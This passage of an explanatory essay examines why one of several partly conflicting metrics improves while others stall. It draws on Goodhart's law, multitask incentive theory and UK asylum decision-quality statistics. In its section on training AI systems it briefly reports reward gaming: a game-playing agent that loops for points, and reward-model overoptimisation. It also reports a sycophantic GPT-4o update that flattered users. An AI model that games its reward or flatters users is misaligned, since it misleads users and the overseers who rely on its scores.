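# Why one metric improves while others stall when several partly conflicting metrics are optimised

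## What does it mean to do well on several metrics at once?

Public agencies, companies and the engineers who train AI systems usually judge performance by more than one metric. A benefits office may track how fast it decides claims, how many of its decisions are right and how much each one costs. A company that trains a chatbot may score its answers for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The people who choose these metrics usually want all of them to improve, but often one improves while the others stall or get worse.

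Sometimes one metric improves while another stalls because the goals conflict in a way that no manager or engineer could remove. In other cases, the cause is how someone wrote the objective, or how people or software pursued it. These cases look much the same on a chart of results, but they call for different remedies.

### Metrics, targets and weights

A *metric* is a number that people use to judge one aspect of performance. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reserves the word for measures that people use to make decisions, where a measure is any rule that assigns a number to a state of affairs. A *target* is a level of a metric that someone has to reach. If the metric is the average wait for a decision, the target might be "under ten days by March".

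One metric is enough to rank any two outcomes, but two metrics may not be, because one office can be faster while another makes fewer mistakes. If one outcome is at least as good as another on every metric and better on at least one, it dominates the other, and nobody who cares about these metrics has a reason to prefer the dominated one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so no metric can improve there unless another gets worse. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the frontier this way for trained systems and point out that it only narrows the choice. To pick a point on it, someone has to decide how much each metric matters.

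The usual way to combine several metrics into one score is a *weighted sum*. Somebody chooses a weight for each metric, multiplies each metric by its weight and adds up the results. A weight is the amount that one unit of its metric adds to the total, so the ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate between their metrics. If speed has weight 2 and accuracy has weight 1, an office that gains one point of speed and loses two of accuracy keeps the same total.

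Metrics rarely conflict everywhere. Two metrics are *partly conflicting* when they improve together over some range but improving one worsens the other over another range. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a lake with a dam. Farmers downstream need stored water for irrigation, and people on the shore want the level to stay within a range that avoids floods and suits recreation. While the lake is low, letting it fill helps both groups. Near the top of the range, more water still helps the farmers but raises the risk of a flood. Speed and accuracy in an office are probably similar. A clerk who stops losing files gets faster and makes fewer mistakes, but once the clerk is well organised, the only way to get faster may be to check less.

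### An office with 60 new hours

Suppose an office is scored on speed and accuracy, and each score equals 10 times the square root of the weekly hours staff spend on it. Returns diminish, so doubling a score takes four times the hours. Staff start with 40 hours a week and split them evenly, so both scores are 10 × √20 = 44.7. The office then gains 60 hours a week and puts all of them into speed. The table compares that choice with others.

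| Use of the hours | Hours on speed | Hours on accuracy | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new hours | 20 | 20 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| All new hours to speed | 80 | 20 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| Even split of 100 hours | 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Just enough speed to hit a target of 80 | 64 | 36 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| Even split, with 36 hours wasted | 32 | 32 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

With 100 hours, the office could have raised accuracy to any level up to 89.4 without letting speed fall below its old level. A manager who sees only the first two rows, where speed doubles and accuracy stays the same, might wrongly conclude that accuracy had reached a ceiling or that the gain in speed had required accuracy to stall.

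Each score squared equals 100 times the hours spent on it, so with 100 hours in use, speed² + accuracy² = 10,000. The frontier is therefore a quarter circle of radius 100, and the 80/20 split and the even split both lie on it. At 80/20 the office faces a *real trade-off*, meaning that without more hours it can raise accuracy only by lowering speed. Moving one hour from speed to accuracy would raise accuracy by 1.1 points and lower speed by 0.6. A score of 75 on both metrics lies outside the circle. It would take 112.5 hours, so no split of 100 hours can reach it.

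Whether the office has also neglected accuracy depends on its manager's priorities. *Neglect* means that a metric stalls because it gets less effort, or less training signal, than the designer's priorities call for. A manager who values a point of accuracy as highly as a point of speed should be unhappy with the 80/20 split, because moving hours to accuracy would gain 1.1 points of accuracy for the loss of 0.6 points of speed, and further moves would keep raising the total until the split is even. The 80/20 split does suit a manager who values speed twice as highly as accuracy.

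If speed has a weight of *w* and accuracy a weight of 1, the best split is the one where the last hour spent on each adds the same amount to the weighted total. This happens when √(speed hours ÷ accuracy hours) = *w*, so a split of 80 hours on speed and 20 on accuracy is best when *w* = √4 = 2. With that weight, the 80/20 split scores 223.6 and the even split 212.1. With equal weights, the even split scores higher, at 141.4 against 134.2.

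So the office behaved as if speed counted double, even if nobody ever wrote that weight down. This ratio is speed's *effective weight*, the influence a metric has on behaviour in practice, whatever its weight on paper. If the original 20 hours of accuracy work were fixed, any ratio of 2 to 1 or higher would have led to the same split, so 2 is only a lower bound. Economists have a theory of why staff divide their effort so unevenly, but the definition does not depend on the cause.

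A single split of the hours can thus lie on the frontier and still leave one metric neglected. The trade-off explains why putting more hours into accuracy would now reduce speed, but not why accuracy failed to improve in a week when 60 more hours became available.

*Slack* is room to improve every metric with existing resources. In the last row of the table, staff spend 36 of the 100 hours typing the same forms into two systems and split the remaining 64 evenly. The office scores 56.6 on each metric, which puts it inside the circle, and ending the double entry would raise both scores to 70.7. A real office can easily have both slack and neglect. Outsiders seldom know where its frontier lies, so they need separate methods to tell the conditions apart.

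The example also illustrates a warning from Hayes and colleagues that doubling the weight on an objective need not double the outcome. Changing the weights from equal to 2 to 1 in favour of speed raises speed by 26 per cent, from 70.7 to 89.4, and cuts accuracy by 37 per cent. A designer who guesses at weights in advance is therefore also guessing how much speed will rise and accuracy will fall.

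### Equal weights with unequal influence

Metrics with equal weights can have unequal influence on a total score, even before anyone changes their behaviour. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who grades her faculty on publications, teaching and administrative work, each weighted at one third. The three scores are uncorrelated, but publication scores have a variance (a measure of spread) of 7, while the other two have a variance of 1. Publications then account for seven ninths of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration for one ninth each. The paper gives the ratio between publications and teaching as 49 to 1, but these figures give 7 to 1. The printed ratio looks like a slip, since the shares of uncorrelated scores must add up to one. With either ratio, the teaching scores are so close together that they hardly affect who ranks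 highest.

Putting all three scores on the same spread removes that distortion, but correlations between the scores can create another. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, they tend to push the total in the same direction, and each has nearly three times the influence of publications. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) also warns that standardised scores need not contribute in proportion to their weights, and offers an algebraic method that makes them do so. Published indices have the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues examined six, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the influence of the components. For most of these indices, no set of non-negative weights could have given the components the importance that the developers had announced.

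In the 1960s, psychologists coined the term "effective weight" for a statistic of this kind: the covariance of a weighted component with the total, divided by the variance of the total. The office's 2 to 1 is an effective weight in a broader sense, since it describes how staff divide their hours, not how a total varies. Engineers who train software on several objectives must consider both senses. According to *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018), the scale of each objective affects the trade-off, so choosing weights also requires a good way to put the objectives on a common scale.

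### Training on rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software by scoring its attempts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. Engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses and rate each one. They then adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and repeat. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. The *policy* is what training changes, which for a language model means its probabilities over possible outputs. The designer's intentions affect this process only to the extent that the reward reflects them.

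A program can often check a sum or a piece of code and issue the reward, but no such check exists for tact or clarity, and paying people to grade every response would cost too much. Engineers therefore train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict human judgements. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training pushes the reward model to give that one the higher score. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so people do not need to keep a consistent absolute scale. The reward model then scores responses in their place while the language model trains.

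With several rewards, each response gets a separate score for each aspect, and designers commonly combine the scores into a weighted sum. According to OpenAI, the set of reward signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the rollout. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI published no weights or measurements, so outsiders cannot verify this diagnosis. However, a reward could lose influence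 in this way even if its own weight stayed the same, because adding a term to a sum usually reduces the share of the existing terms.

A *specification failure* occurs when people or software successfully pursue the stated objective but produce something its designer did not want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, distinguish between what a designer wants, the objective the designer writes down, and what the system then does. In one of their examples, a boat in a racing video game was trained to earn points. It could earn the most by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly catching fire, so it learned to do that instead of finishing the race. Organisations fail in the same way. If leaders want staff to understand a subject but only require them to attend a yearly session, staff are likely to sit through it and ignore it.

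A metric can be neglected because the objective gives it too little weight or because people fail to maximise a well-chosen objective. Suppose the office manager wanted equal attention to speed and accuracy but wrote a bonus scheme that paid double for speed. Staff who split their effort 80/20 in favour of speed would earn the largest bonus available, so the fault would be in the scheme. If the scheme paid equally for both and staff still drifted to 80/20, they would earn 134.2 points, when an even split would have earned 141.4. In that case the scheme would reflect what the manager wanted, but staff would have failed to maximise their score under it.

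### Goodhart's law, for one metric and for several

The best-known warning about metrics is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's own claim was narrower and concerned monetary policy. He wrote that a reliable pattern in the data is likely to break down when the authorities start using it for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the popular wording to Keith Hoskin and its spread to Marilyn Strathern.

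Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, a metric equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting the top scorers also selects for luck, and their true quality falls a little short of their scores. This happens with every inexact metric. In the extremal variant, a relationship that held over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. An office that cuts its decision time from twenty days to ten may well have improved, but one that decides every case in ten minutes has probably stopped reading the files. In the causal variant, an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, as when a teacher raises grades by changing them in the register. The adversarial variant involves other people pursuing their own aims. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where the authorities paid a bounty for dead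 cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it.

How much optimising a metric harms the underlying goal varies more than the popular wording suggests. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the metric as the goal plus an error and study what happens to the goal as selection demands ever higher values of the metric. In what they call the benign case, goal and error both follow bell curves, the goal varies more, and the goal keeps rising. If the error is independent of the goal and has half its variance, the goal's expected value rises about two thirds as fast as the metric's threshold. The correlation between metric and goal among the top scorers still fades to zero. In what they call the strong case, extreme errors are fairly common and the largest ones tend to accompany low values of the goal, so selecting on the metric drives the goal towards its minimum. These are theorems about assumed distributions,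 and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how often real metrics resemble either case.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which one reward model stood in for human judgement and supplied the labels for training a second, imperfect one. Optimising the second model's score too far can lower the score given by the first. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that in such runs the training reward typically keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines. One symptom is long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than before.

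In each of these examples, the problem is a mismatch between a metric and the goal behind it. Manheim and Garrabrant analyse only a single metric and remark in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics. Each of several metrics can indeed decay in any of the four ways, but the office has a problem that is missing from their list. Its speed and accuracy scores are both sound. Nobody cheats, no statistical relationship collapses, and a manager can see from the two scores exactly how the office is doing. Accuracy stalls because of how the two metrics combine in practice, so making the same two scores more precise would not fix it.

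*Embracing Contradiction (2025)* argues that a model is less exposed to Goodhart's law if its developers evaluate and optimise it on several mutually inconsistent metrics. Majka and El-Mhamdi also think that a combination of proxies might be more robust than any single one, though they leave the rule for combining them to future work. The argument is persuasive about gaming, because a trick that inflates the speed score will often lower the accuracy score. But the lower accuracy score deters staff only if accuracy has enough effective weight. If speed has twice the effective weight of accuracy, staff can give up 1.9 points of accuracy for each point of speed and still raise their combined score.

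## Why does effort go to one metric when several count?

Staff in the example office let accuracy stall although both scores were sound and they had enough time to raise both. The standard economic explanation comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991). Their *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents feared they would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills tested.

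The model has an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent). The employer announces a fixed sum plus a rate of pay for each measure of performance, and the worker then decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort burdens the worker, for example by taking time or causing fatigue. The employer cannot see effort directly, only the measures, each of which equals the worker's effort plus a random error. The size of the error varies by task, and a task with an infinite error variance cannot be measured at all.

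Errors make pay depend partly on luck. Workers who dislike risk want compensation for that, which in the model equals half the variance of their pay multiplied by *r*, where *r* measures how much they dislike risk. The joint gain to both sides is the value of the work minus the worker's cost of effort and this compensation. The fixed sum only determines how they divide that gain. The best contract therefore sets the rates that make the joint gain largest, given how the worker will respond.

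### Two tasks

Let t₁ be a clerk's effort on speed and t₂ the effort on accuracy, with pay rates a₁ and a₂. Suppose the two efforts together cost the clerk

½(t₁² + t₂²) + *k*t₁t₂

Because of the squared terms, each further unit of effort on a task costs more than the last. The final term links the tasks, so one more unit of effort on accuracy costs t₂ + *k*t₁. If *k* is positive, effort on speed raises the cost of effort on accuracy, and the tasks are *substitutes*. They might require the same hours or concentration. The tasks are *complements* if *k* is negative, because effort on one then lowers the cost of effort on the other. For example, a clerk who sorts the files to work faster may also find them easier to check. The derivation requires *k* to be between −1 and 1.

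The clerk adds effort to each task until the pay for one more unit equals its cost:

a₁ = t₁ + *k*t₂

a₂ = t₂ + *k*t₁

Multiplying the second equation by *k* and subtracting it from the first leaves a₁ − *k*a₂ = (1 − *k*²)t₁. The same steps work for the other task, so

t₁ = (a₁ − *k*a₂) / (1 − *k*²)

t₂ = (a₂ − *k*a₁) / (1 − *k*²)

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) uses the same cost function to study performance pay. The employer's priorities affect the clerk only through the two rates and don't appear in either formula.

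Now suppose the employer raises the rate for speed from 1 to 1.5 and leaves the rate for accuracy at 1.

| *k* | Speed effort before | Speed effort after | Accuracy effort before | Accuracy effort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (substitutes) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 (unrelated) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 (complements) | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

Effort on speed rises in every row. Each extra unit of it changes effort on accuracy by −*k* units, so effort on accuracy falls when *k* is positive, stays the same when *k* is zero and rises when *k* is negative. In the first row, the clerk's total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, but the effort spent on checking falls by half.

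In the middle row, the tasks do not interfere with each other. Accuracy stalls because nobody has raised the pay for it, so a flat metric does not prove that two goals conflict. Prendergast (1999) describes multitasking as a shift of activity towards the tasks that an employer pays for and away from the rest. Economists usually summarise the theory this way, but the description fits only the first row. Field data are needed to tell which row a real workplace is in.

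The balance between the rates matters more than their level. If the employer raises both by half, both efforts rise by half, whatever the value of *k*. With *k* at 0.5, an employer who raises the rate for speed to 1.5 has to raise the rate for accuracy to 1.25 to keep effort on accuracy at 0.67. If the rate for speed reaches 2 while the rate for accuracy stays at 1, effort on accuracy falls to zero. As *k* approaches 1, effort becomes interchangeable between the tasks, and even a small difference in pay shifts all of it to the better-paid task.

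### When one task is harder to measure

One reason an employer who values accuracy might pay less for it is measurement error. Suppose a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer and *k* is 0.5. With exact measures, the best rate for each task is 1, and the clerk puts 0.67 into each. Now suppose inspectors recheck only a few files per clerk, so an unlucky sample can cost a careful clerk money. If σ₂² is the variance of the error in the accuracy measure and *r*σ₂² is 0.25, Bénabou and Tirole's formula for two tasks with noisy measures gives a best rate of 0.9 for speed and 0.8 for accuracy. Effort on accuracy falls to 0.47, while effort on speed stays at 0.67.

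The employer cuts the rate for speed although the speed measure is still exact. A high rate for accuracy would make the clerk's pay depend more on luck, so the employer protects accuracy partly by making speed less tempting. Holmstrom and Milgrom state the general rule that the harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the case for strong incentives on any other activity that competes with it. In the formula in Bénabou and Tirole's appendix, when the tasks are substitutes, the best rate for one falls as the noise in the other rises. They write in their summary that the rate rises, which looks like a slip.

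If the error grows further, the best contract changes abruptly. Once *r*σ₂² passes 0.5 in this example, the employer does better to pay the full rate of 1 for speed and nothing for accuracy, and the clerk stops working on accuracy. So even an employer who values both tasks equally and sets pay perfectly can end up with one of them abandoned. That employer would benefit from a better measure of accuracy but not from different pay rates.

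This result assumes that a fast office is worth something even if nobody checks the files. If speed without accuracy is worthless, the best response to a poor measure is to weaken the incentive for speed instead.

### Why weak incentives can be best

Holmstrom and Milgrom work out the case of teachers whose pupils sit an imperfect test of basic skills, with no measure at all of higher-order thinking. If teachers only responded to pay and the tasks were substitutes, they would put nothing into thinking skills. The paper therefore assumes that teachers do some of this work without a bonus. The best rate for basic skills is then

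a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on basic skills and on thinking skills, and σ₁² is the variance of the test's error. C₁₁ and C₂₂ give how steeply the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task. C₁₂ gives how much effort on one task adds to the marginal cost of the other. With the cost function above, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is *k*, so the formula becomes

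a₁ = (B₁ − *k*B₂) / [1 + *r*σ₁²(1 − *k*²)]

The numerator comes from comparing the gains and losses from a slightly higher bonus. The increase draws extra effort into basic skills and, if the tasks are substitutes, takes *k* times as much away from thinking skills. Each extra unit of effort on basic skills is worth B₁ to the school and costs the teacher a₁, while the lost teaching of thinking skills is worth *k*B₂. If the test is exact, the school should raise the bonus until B₁ − a₁ equals *k*B₂. The denominator lowers the bonus further to allow for the risk teachers bear.

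If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and the test is exact, the best bonus is 0.5 when *k* is 0.5, 1 when *k* is 0, and 1.5 when *k* is −0.5. For complements, the best bonus exceeds the direct value of basic skills because it also encourages the teaching that nobody can measure. For substitutes, it can fall to zero even with a perfect test, as it does when *k* is 0.5 and thinking skills are worth twice as much as basic skills. If thinking skills are worth more than that, the formula gives a negative rate, which would pay teachers less for higher scores. Teachers who can lower the scores without effort would then do so, so the best rate is still zero.

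Now suppose that teachers get 0.7 of satisfaction from each unit of effort on thinking skills, that *k* is 0.5, and that each kind of teaching is again worth 1 to the school. Effort means effort beyond the lessons the school can require. The table leaves out test error and includes the teachers' satisfaction in the joint gain.

| Bonus rate for basic skills | Effort on basic skills | Effort on thinking skills | Joint gain |
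|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.945 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.960 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.793 |

The half-strength bonus is best, but paying no bonus loses only 0.015 of the gain, while paying the full value of basic skills loses 0.167. Teachers ignore any bonus below 0.35 because it is worth less to them than the effort of the first unit of extra drilling. A school that wants any effect must therefore accept the risk that comes with a bonus of at least that size. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe this as a fixed cost of providing incentives. In this example, a little test error is enough to make a fixed wage better than every possible bonus, which happens once *r*σ₁² exceeds about 0.13.

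They also prove a stronger result for a builder who renovates a home. Finishing on time is measurable, but courtesy and attention to detail are not, and without them the job is worth nothing to the homeowner. The builder can shift effort freely between the two and is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price, however it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for the split that suits the job. With any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all effort into finishing on time, and the job loses its value. A fixed price is therefore best even if the builder does not mind risk.

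The paper uses this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial projects are more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention another plausible reason, which is that homeowners often change the design midway, and this would cancel a deadline clause.

Strong incentives can work if they reward both of a job's competing goals. Franchisees of fast-food chains pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, whereas managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees also own the long-term value of their stores, which discourages them from neglecting it to raise this year's sales. A salaried manager with a large sales bonus would not have that reason to protect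 the store's long-term value.

They also cite studies of electronics firms, in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own sales force or used independent agents. These findings suggest that employers choose contracts roughly as the theory predicts. But the findings don't include how workers divided their effort, so they are weaker evidence about how a bonus for one task affects work on a task that earns no bonus.

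An employer can also encourage a task by removing whatever competes with it. According to MIT Sloan, Holmstrom advised in his Nobel lecture, "Don't incentivize competing tasks." A firm might forbid outside work or give the competing tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when a firm splits many small tasks between two workers, it should give the easily measured ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other. Lecture slides by Holmstrom (2018) pair weak incentives with many constraints and close monitoring of how people work, and strong incentives with freedom and close monitoring of results. An employer who pays a fixed wage can therefore still direct effort in other ways.

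### Measures that respond to the wrong effort

A measure can also mislead when it contains no random error. Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that pay based on a measure that differs from the employer's objective generally fails to give workers ideal incentives, even when they do not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that workers in his model put effort into the wrong situations because the measure is an imperfect guide to when effort is worth most.

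Suppose a benefits office pays clerks for each file they close. A unit of effort spent deciding claims properly closes one file and is worth 1 to the office. A unit spent sending back applications over trivial omissions closes two files but does 0.75 of harm, because claimants have to apply again. Let *k* be 0, so that neither activity makes the other harder. If the office pays 1 per file, a clerk puts 1 unit of effort into deciding claims and 2 into sending applications back. The clerk closes five files, and the service is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. If the office doubles the rate, the clerk closes ten files and the harm also doubles.

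The count of closed files is exact and responds strongly to effort, yet the best rate for it is zero. If sending applications back were useless rather than harmful, the best rate would be 0.2 and the joint gain would be 0.1, a fifth of what the office could achieve by paying only for proper decisions. Collecting more data would not help, because the count has no error to average out. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a performance measure.

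Distortion can look the same as competition between tasks. Suppose the number of closed files rises while the share of correct decisions falls. The clerks may have too little time left for checking, which is a matter of *k*, or they may have found a worthless way to close files, which is a flaw in the measure. Giving accuracy a higher rate could help in the first case. In the second, the office would also need to stop counting returned applications as closed.

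### Assumptions and motivation

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay rises in a straight line with each measure and that workers choose their effort once. Their earlier work showed that these seemingly severe restrictions offset each other, so the same contract is best when workers can adjust their effort continuously as results come in, provided the errors accumulate as a steady random drift. They think the model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. It fits targets less well, because a clerk whose bonus depends on reaching a threshold gains nothing by going beyond it.

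The allowance for risk is open to doubt, because *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) questions the usual prediction that employers offer weaker incentives in more uncertain environments. But much of the case for weak incentives does not depend on that allowance. The term *k*B₂ does not involve risk, the result for the builder holds for someone who does not mind risk, and Baker's distortion arises without any risk.

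The single number *k* is a bigger simplification, because when metrics partly conflict, its sign can change as an office becomes better organised. An employer who tries a small speed bonus in a disorganised office might see accuracy improve and wrongly conclude that a larger bonus would improve it further.

Workers who care about a task behave as if someone were paying them for it. If a teacher gets *m* of satisfaction from each unit of effort on thinking skills, *m* takes the place of the missing pay rate, and effort on thinking skills becomes (*m* − *k*a₁) / (1 − *k*²). A more dedicated teacher has a higher *m* and so does more of the work that nobody measures. If *m* is zero and the tasks are substitutes, the teacher does none of it, so anyone who applies the model to an AI agent has to ask what could correspond to *m*.

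But dedication does not justify a larger bonus. In Bénabou and Tirole's version with an exact measure, the best bonus rate is B₁ − *k*B₂, which does not depend on *m*, as long as workers put some effort into both tasks. A stronger bonus draws as much effort away from the unmeasured task among dedicated staff as among indifferent ones. The calculation also assumes that *m* is fixed. If bonuses made people care less about the work itself, the unmeasured task would lose more effort than the formula predicts, and it could lose effort even where *k* is zero.

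Employers who understand all this may still set bonus rates too high. Bénabou and Tirole consider firms that compete for talented workers but cannot tell in advance which workers are talented. A high bonus rate is worth most to people who expect to score well, so firms use it to attract them. In equilibrium, the rate for highly skilled workers is too high, and they put too little effort into tasks such as managing risk or helping colleagues. If only one firm lowered its rate, it would lose its best people to rivals. A legal cap on bonuses can improve the outcome, but it can also make it worse if firms compete through less efficient perks instead.

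## What happened when public services were pressed for speed and savings?

In Britain, the Home Office, which handles immigration, had to decide asylum claims faster, and the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had to spend less on helping taxpayers. Auditors found that other parts of both services got worse, but the evidence is stronger for some causal links than for others.

### The pledge to clear old asylum claims

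Asylum seekers ask for protection from persecution or serious harm in their own country. A Home Office caseworker usually interviews them and makes an initial decision. Those who are refused can appeal to an independent tribunal, which the Ministry of Justice funds. People granted protection have to leave Home Office accommodation, and those with nowhere to live turn to their local council.

In December 2022 the government promised that within a year it would clear the "legacy backlog" of asylum claims, those made before a new asylum law took effect in June 2022. The Home Office made nearly 76,000 initial decisions in 2023, more than four times as many as in 2022, according to *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) by the National Audit Office, Parliament's independent spending watchdog.

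John Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, explains in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that the Home Office recruited over 800 caseworkers between January and September 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required. It also introduced a standard two-hour interview. A streamlined process let caseworkers skip the interview when a claim was clearly well supported. At the end of 2023, the Home Office announced that it had cleared the legacy backlog, although it later described this as deciding all "workable" cases.

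The total number of cases waiting for an initial decision, old and new, also fell. It peaked at 134,046 in June 2023, according to Home Office statistics. Tuckett gives 97,787 for the end of that year and about 58,500 for October 2025, less than half the peak. The Home Office aimed to get below 50,000 by September 2025, then moved the deadline to December and reached the target in November. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers, gives a backlog of 80,000 for September 2025. That figure is probably higher because it counts people, and one case can cover a whole family.

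### What happened to the quality of decisions

Home Office staff check a sample of decisions and score each from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are satisfactory, with minor errors at most. A 3 means at least one significant error, such as a serious omission. A 4 means at least one "fail" error, though the outcome is probably still correct. A 5 means the outcome is probably wrong, or the fail error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding. The Home Office aims for at least 75 per cent of decisions to score 1 or 2.

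Tuckett's figures for the main units that decide adult claims show how far they were from that target.

| Period | Satisfactory (1 or 2) | Unsatisfactory, outcome judged correct (3 or 4) | Outcome probably wrong, or special-policy failure (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

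Other figures for the same years differ from Tuckett's. In an often-quoted Home Office series, satisfactory decisions fell from 72 per cent to 52 per cent in 2023-24, while Tuckett gives 45 per cent for that year. The National Audit Office reports that 42 per cent of sampled decisions had significant or fail errors in the year to May 2025, while Tuckett's figures for the year to March 2025 imply 49 per cent. For the year to October 2025, the Home Office calculated that 62 per cent of decisions were satisfactory and the inspectors calculated 54 per cent, and they could not reconcile the two figures. The exact level is uncertain, but every figure is below 75 per cent.

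The 75 per cent target was the Home Office's own, so this can be called neglect in the sense used earlier. In July 2025, when none of the main units was meeting its quality target, managers raised the output targets and left the quality targets unchanged. Senior managers told inspectors that quality and output mattered equally. But in a survey of caseworkers that month, 84 per cent said their seniors prioritised quantity, 2 per cent said quality and 11 per cent said both. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond, but the change in targets supports the majority's view.

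Tuckett also blames rushed recruitment, short training, the structure of interviews and a lack of feedback. In the same survey, 77 per cent of caseworkers disagreed that two hours was enough for a thorough interview. Inspectors who read case files found interviewers asking claimants to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts. Repeat interviews then used up some of the time saved. Between October 2024 and June 2025, 18 per cent of completed interviews required another interview, compared with 2 per cent in the period covered by an inspection in 2021. The earlier system had no time limit, so interviewers needed fewer second sessions just to finish an interview. But poor practice in the first interview accounted for up to three quarters of the repeats ordered on quality grounds in February 2025.

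The recruits' inexperience probably explains much of the fall in quality. Managers told the National Audit Office that a caseworker took about seven months to become fully effective, and Tuckett found that those who left typically did so after about 11 months. But the inexperience was partly a result of the pledge, since the Home Office had lowered its entry requirements to get more decisions made.

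Pressure for output cannot explain the fall by itself. Inspectors had already complained of a "relentless" focus on productivity in 2021, yet between July 2019 and December 2020 decisions had met the 75 per cent target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. The hurried recruitment and the two-hour interview came later, so they are more likely causes. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

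From 2023-24 to the year ending October 2025, the share of satisfactory decisions rose by about eight percentage points while the backlog kept shrinking, so the record does not show that quality had to fall whenever speed rose. The samples contained about 1,000 decisions in the first period and 3,000 in the last, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Recruits may have gained experience, or a quality improvement plan introduced in March 2025 may have helped. Either would mean that the Home Office had been operating inside its frontier, with room to improve both speed and quality.

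### How serious were the errors?

The quality score also counts faults that a supervisor could correct without changing the outcome. The share of decisions in the worst category stayed at 6 or 7 per cent throughout. The checkers thought most of the unsatisfactory decisions had the correct outcome.

The Home Office has drawn up plans to call decisions with scores of 3 and 4 "correct decisions with errors" in its public reports. On Tuckett's latest figures, it could then describe 94 per cent of sampled decisions as correct without improving any of them. Tuckett warns that the new label could lead to more such low-quality decisions.

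Some internal checks suggest more serious problems. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence and were therefore likely to be wrong. Another unit reviews some refusals before they reach the tribunal, and 74 per cent of those it withdrew in 2024 had been incorrect or partly flawed. The first sample is small, and the second contains only decisions that reviewers had already chosen to withdraw, so neither gives an error rate for asylum decisions in general. The first does show a weakness in judging quality by appeals, because people granted asylum by mistake have no reason to appeal.

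The Home Office disputes parts of Tuckett's account. It told him that staff turnover was lower than in 2021, and that since November 2024 a more flexible model had allowed at least two and a half hours for an interview, and up to three where necessary. In its *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2024), which replied to the previous inspection, it wrote that it had sped up processing "whilst maintaining the integrity of the system". Its managers later told the National Audit Office that they had learned a lot from the 2023 surge about what affects quality. They have since restored stricter recruitment and introduced coaching for caseworkers with gaps in their knowledge.

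### From one queue to another

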